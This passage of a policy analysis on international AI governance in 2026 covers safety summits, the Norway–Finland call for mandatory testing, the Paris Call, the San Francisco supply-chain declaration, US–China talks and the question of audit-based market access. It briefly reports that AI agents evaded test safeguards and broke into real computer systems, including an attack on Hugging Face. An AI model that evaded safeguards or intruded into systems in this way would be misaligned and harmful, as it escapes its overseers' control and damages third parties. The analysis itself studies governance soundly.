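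Barrett also warns that countries' generally good compliance with treaties should not reassure us, because they may sign only treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. Compliance with an undemanding AI treaty would therefore not prove that countries would accept one that required much more of them.

The claim that a treaty would make the United States lose its lead counts against the treaty only if the lead is worth the danger of racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that it is, even for the likely winner. They argue that a race makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control and a preventive war by a country that fears defeat. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they think that a country that races encourages its rivals to race too. Roussel and colleagues make a similar argument, but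 Dung is an author of both papers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. None of these models can show how sure Washington should be that Beijing will race, which is a matter of judgement. Under a minimum-participation clause, the United States would at least not be bound until China had joined. After that, US safety would depend on whether inspectors could detect cheating early enough for the United States to catch up.

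## Which coalitions have formed, and whose interests do they follow?

None of the international groupings on AI that existed in early December 2026 could punish a member for leaving, and none required much sacrifice to join. They may therefore last, but mainly because they ask for little that their members wouldn't do anyway, as Barrett warned about treaties in general. A government's signature is much better evidence of what the government would like developers or other countries to do than of what it would give up for safety.

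News reports often mix up three aims. Some countries want safety rules for frontier developers, wherever they are based. The United States wants foreign governments to leave its AI companies alone, and has mostly pursued this by itself. And some countries want secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy, which officials also call AI "security" even though it involves no model testing.

### How the summits moved away from safety

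Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* lists the organisers' aims as scientific agreement on the risks, a place for companies to present their safety frameworks, and groundwork for cooperation on cross-border dangers. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks become too severe, according to CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*. Members had to pay for some expert staff but took on no duty to regulate.

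France held the third summit in February 2025 and changed its subject. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, mentions safety once, in a list of priorities that also covers access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use. Sixty-one countries signed it, including China and India (Aktuálně.cz, *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. Washington objected to heavy regulation, as Vance said in his speech at the summit, while a British spokesperson told The Standard that the text did too little on "harder questions around national security".

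The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, made a similar turn. In 2023 it wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but the leaders' statement on AI at its 2025 summit in Canada was about prosperity and dealt mostly with getting public services and small firms to use the technology. India then hosted the "AI Impact Summit", on the theme of welfare for all, in New Delhi in February 2026. Three months earlier, Prime Minister Modi had asked for a global compact on AI that included human oversight and a ban on criminal uses. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that in the same speech he asked for easier movement of skilled workers and for open-source technology.

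Much of the change in the summits' focus reflects the interests of their hosts. France used its summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment, and India has millions of engineers who would benefit from easier visas. When a summit has no binding commitments, little stops the next host from changing the subject.

Safety was back on the agenda at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. President Macron urged the members to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" to set guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. A few days earlier, the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Macron welcomed the admission that such models could be dangerous but criticised how the United States had acted on it.

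### Twenty countries ask for mandatory tests

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement with leaders of 18 other countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
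- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatory countries are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch.

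The call is not binding and, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), sets no threshold, founds no agency and creates no testing regime. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing this. An AI agency would need similar agreements from the United States and China, where nearly all the leading labs are.

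None of those labs is based in the 20 signatory countries, so the main cost of the tests would fall on foreign companies. Firms in the signatory countries would pay only slightly more for AI, and citizens would be less exposed to accidents that started abroad. This is a good bargain for countries that import their AI, as most of the signatories do.

Economic interest doesn't explain why the call came in September 2026, though, because Norway was just as dependent on foreign AI in 2024. The statement refers to AI systems that had recently evaded test safeguards and broken into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Støre told Norwegian media that he was responding to warnings from people at the AI companies. The call came nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

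The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He objected to international control as such, so the call's moderate wording would hardly have changed his answer.

### The Paris Call and Britain's plan for the G20

Macron organised a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Only six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Unlike the September statement, it also includes companies. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six smaller developers signed, along with four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration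 on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Signatories will also work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Even without penalties, that could help a bank or hospital choose between two models. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that such promises had failed before because no regulator followed them up.

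According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, the prime ministers of Britain and Japan and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but none of their governments signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on how to assess risks but stressed that states could choose different ways of supervising models.

Britain prefers to work through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails: people can detect and stop an AI system that goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney,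 welcomed the plan the next day, according to El Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Alarm also played a part. Burnham quoted a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the institute said it was highly uncertain. A cyberattack that officials believe used AI had just forced the country's work and pensions ministry offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

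The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry about AI. Turobov takes this as a sign of real cooperation, but it may show only that diplomats leave out whatever one member would refuse to sign. If so, a compact with demanding tests would be hard to agree on. The 2027 leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, and Burnham says the world can't wait that long to act. His government plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Switzerland will host a separate summit in Geneva in 2027, the next in the series that began at Bletchley.

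Britain has made smaller agreements with two countries that signed both autumn declarations. Its partnership with Canada covers compatible security standards, confidential information about risks and possibly joint evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines similar work on testing with plans for data centres and military AI. Agreements between testing institutes get little attention, but they could make it much easier for countries to accept each other's test results.

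### A coalition for chips and ports

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group Washington launched in December 2025 to make technology supply chains less dependent on hostile suppliers. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were to sign a week later, according to a US official cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

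The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines two things that members want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give an opponent a military advantage or economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy and communications networks. The text mentions misuse of technology as a risk, but it does not require anyone to test a model, report a dangerous capability or delay a release.

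One of the five planned working groups will deal with "SI security and resilience". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, though according to a footnote it means artificial intelligence for some participants. That group could take up model safety, and protecting model weights from theft would serve both safety and supply security. Another group will deal with "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Washington could use it to argue against European-style rules, although the declaration does not commit members to weaker regulation.

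The declaration is therefore not a coalition against foreign safety rules, and no formal coalition against them exists. The United States opposes such rules through summit speeches and trade pressure on Europe. It may not need partners, because few other countries have large AI companies that foreign rules would burden.

Its partners in San Francisco want other things from Washington, above all chips. In the text they signed, members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but they don't promise anyone chips or models. Singapore signed it one day before the Commerce Department published the November chip rule, which covers shipments to Singapore. Membership evidently didn't exempt Singapore from the rule, at least not immediately.

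### The United States, China and the countries in between

At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that officials relied on direct contact instead. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

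When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent called this a major achievement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody has announced a way to check compliance with the new agreement.

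An incident channel suits both governments because it costs almost nothing and slows neither side's developers. It also addresses a shared danger, that one country could mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. A limit on training would slow developers. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the race model, a leader with a safe margin should be more willing to slow down than its rival. Trump instead treats the lead as a reason to keep going, which makes sense if he thinks an accident is unlikely or not much worse than losing the race.

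Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, but the two sides still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They may meet again in Miami in December.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. An organisation for sharing technology suits China, whose developers publish many open-weight models and struggle to buy the best chips. It also appeals to poorer countries that want access to the technology more than audits. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" and dividing countries by ideology. Amodei's pacing proposal is open to the same criticism, because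 democratic countries' labs would agree on limits first and China would join only at the third step. To Beijing, a plan to slow everyone down can easily look like containment when it starts in Washington and American chip controls stay in place.

Southeast Asia's governments have different interests in AI regulation, which makes a regional position difficult. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, has published a voluntary guide to AI governance. Singapore is the only member that signed either the September call or the San Francisco Declaration. Malaysia wants data centres, the Philippines is worried about its call centres, and Singapore sells services to companies from around the world. ASEAN decides by consensus, so it would struggle to adopt a strict rule that any member dislikes.

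| Grouping | Members | What they agreed to | Cost of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Expert staff |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | 61 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Broad priorities such as access, innovation and jobs | Almost none |
| Norway–Finland call (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Ask for mandatory tests and explore a UN institution | Some risk of annoying Washington |
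| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups | Common risk assessments and incident warnings | Some disclosure and outside testing for the companies |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | The US and 9 partners | Protect chip supply chains and infrastructure | Closer alignment with American controls, and some risk of annoying China |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | The US and China | An incident channel, talks on testing, and humans in military decisions | Very little so far |

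### Do countries join the groupings that suit them?

The earlier predictions by country type fit some of this record well and some of it badly.

| Country | Predicted position | What it did in autumn 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (home of frontier developers) | Prefers cheap or voluntary rules | Rejected international control and led the supply-chain declaration | Good |
| Finland (data-centre host) | Avoids costly rules on training | Co-led the call for tests before deployment | Fair |
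| Netherlands (supplier of chip inputs) | Supports tests, restricts exports mainly under pressure | Signed both the call and the Paris Call | Good |
| Japan and South Korea (suppliers of chip inputs) | Support tests | Signed only the San Francisco Declaration | Poor |
| Kenya and South Africa (AI importers) | Welcome foreign safety tests | Signed the call | Good |
| India and the Philippines (AI importers with exposed office workers) | Welcome foreign safety tests | Did not sign the call at its launch. India signed the San Francisco Declaration | Poor |

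Finland's position is less surprising because a test before deployment doesn't stop Google from building data centres in Finland, and the developer pays for it. A Finnish proposal to limit training runs would have been much stronger evidence against the prediction.

The absences are harder to interpret, because the call remained open to new signatories and a government may not have had time to study it before the UN meeting. South Korea has its own AI law, so its absence hardly means that it opposes regulation. India's absence is more puzzling, because Modi had asked for a global compact with "safety by design" less than a year earlier. India wants chips, investment and reliable access to American models, all of which depend more on the United States than on Norway, so it had more to gain from the San Francisco Declaration.

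Security alliances alone don't explain who stayed out of the September call, since twelve of the 20 countries that signed it have a defence treaty with the United States. But of the ten countries in the San Francisco Declaration, only Australia, Singapore and the UAE had signed the call. Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which rely heavily on American military technology, did not sign. Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas* reports that Burnham, in the UN speech where he promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, also announced a partnership with the United States to defend infrastructure with AI. He may have seen little point in joining a statement that Trump was about to attack, particularly as Britain was planning its own initiative.

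Fear of American retaliation is a weaker explanation than it looks. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed the call in September, and the United States still accepted them as partners in San Francisco eight weeks later. The United States apparently doesn't punish countries for asking for safety tests in a non-binding statement. A law that fined American companies would be a better test, and Europe's experience suggests that the United States would react differently to one.

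The UAE benefits from joining almost every coalition. It needs American chips for its data centres, and the chip rule makes an exception for approved companies there, so good relations with Washington have direct commercial value. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that the UAE has also made agreements with OpenAI. The UAE gave up little by signing the call, because no leading lab is based there, and signing made it look like a responsible place to run AI. At the Paris Peace Forum in November, it and dozens of other countries also signed a declaration on children. According to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*, Macron said the signatories had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing and authorisation. Taken literally, this is stricter than anything in the September call, but the target date for results is 2045.

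Canada also has mixed interests. It wants safety rules, but it is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the Paris Call. A common testing standard could help Cohere win customers who don't trust a small company's own claims, but the fixed cost of expensive tests would burden Cohere more than OpenAI. Canada therefore has an industrial reason, besides public safety, to want tests that are credible and cheap.

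Economic interest explains fairly well what each country asks for and who would pay for it. It can't explain why so many governments acted between late September and the end of November, when their industries had barely changed. The obvious reason is public alarm after the summer's incidents, so some of this support could fade if a year passes without another serious accident.

### Could middle powers make market access depend on audits?

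Besides signing statements, middle powers could bar a company from selling a frontier model in any of their countries unless the model had passed an agreed test and the company had let in independent auditors. In the September call, the signatories ask for mandatory tests but don't say they will close their markets to untested models.

Suppose a lab earns a profit of $100 million a year in each of 20 countries, and an audit costs it $300 million a year, mostly because of delays. If one country requires the audit, the lab will leave that country. If all 20 require it and accept the same result, the lab will comply, because leaving would lose it $2 billion a year. If each requires a separate audit, the total cost is $6 billion a year and the lab will leave all 20. Combined market size therefore helps countries enforce audits only if they recognise each other's tests, which is why agreements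 between testing institutes matter.

Counting the whole EU, the economies behind the September call would form a large bloc, producing roughly a quarter of the world's output. But the EU makes up about 70 percent of that and already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. The other signatories would enlarge the European market by about two fifths, which is considerable but would not create a new power on the scale of the United States.

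How much pressure the bloc could apply depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the gap between the best models and cheap or open ones the "frontier premium". It describes four possible futures based on the size of this premium and the speed of progress. The most dangerous for middle powers is "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the premium is large. The United States then has the means and a reason to keep the best models for itself and a few friendly countries.

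The duopoly model shows why the premium matters. AI-using firms lose 44 percent of their benefit if one of two equally good developers leaves their market, 21 percent if one of three leaves, and all of it if the only supplier leaves. A government that depends on a single American lab can't credibly threaten to shut that lab out, because the country's own banks and hospitals would suffer first. The threat is credible when there are several good suppliers, but some of them probably publish open weights, and auditors can't stop people from downloading a model that never passed the test.

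A condition on sales also works only if the lab is free to sell. Two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries, and Washington then ended that access overnight. No Canadian or Norwegian audit rule could have prevented this. Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore advise some countries to find a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The Netherlands has one because its machines are essential for making advanced chips. But using that position to obtain safety audits would be risky. Members of the San Francisco Declaration promise to work together against "economic coercion", and a Dutch threat to withhold machines would look a lot like that, even if the drafters had China in mind.

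Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep "meaningful technological agency". They could do this by building their own frontier model. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and researchers at several European institutes have proposed that countries pool their computing power, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). Having their own model would make a threat to exclude an American lab more believable. But Canada's investment in the AI company Cohere is only about 0.2 percent of what the biggest American cloud companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and most of the chips for a joint project would still be American-designed.

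Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as a natural coordinator, although it calls the September statement "just a call to action". Other countries want the testing ability of Britain's AI Security Institute because few of them can test a frontier model themselves. A common test could start at the institute. The EU could use its law to penalise companies that refuse the test, and other countries could adopt the same requirement.

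Such an arrangement would hold well as long as the tests were cheap. Labs would comply, and a country that dropped the requirement would gain almost nothing, since it would get the same models at nearly the same price. The arrangement would be harder to maintain if a lab refused to take a test and kept its best model out of the bloc. Each member could then get the model for its own firms by dropping the requirement, and the first to do so would give its firms a head start over competitors elsewhere in the bloc. A bloc that wanted to demand long delays or the power to halt a model would have to agree beforehand on how to stay united through several months without the model.
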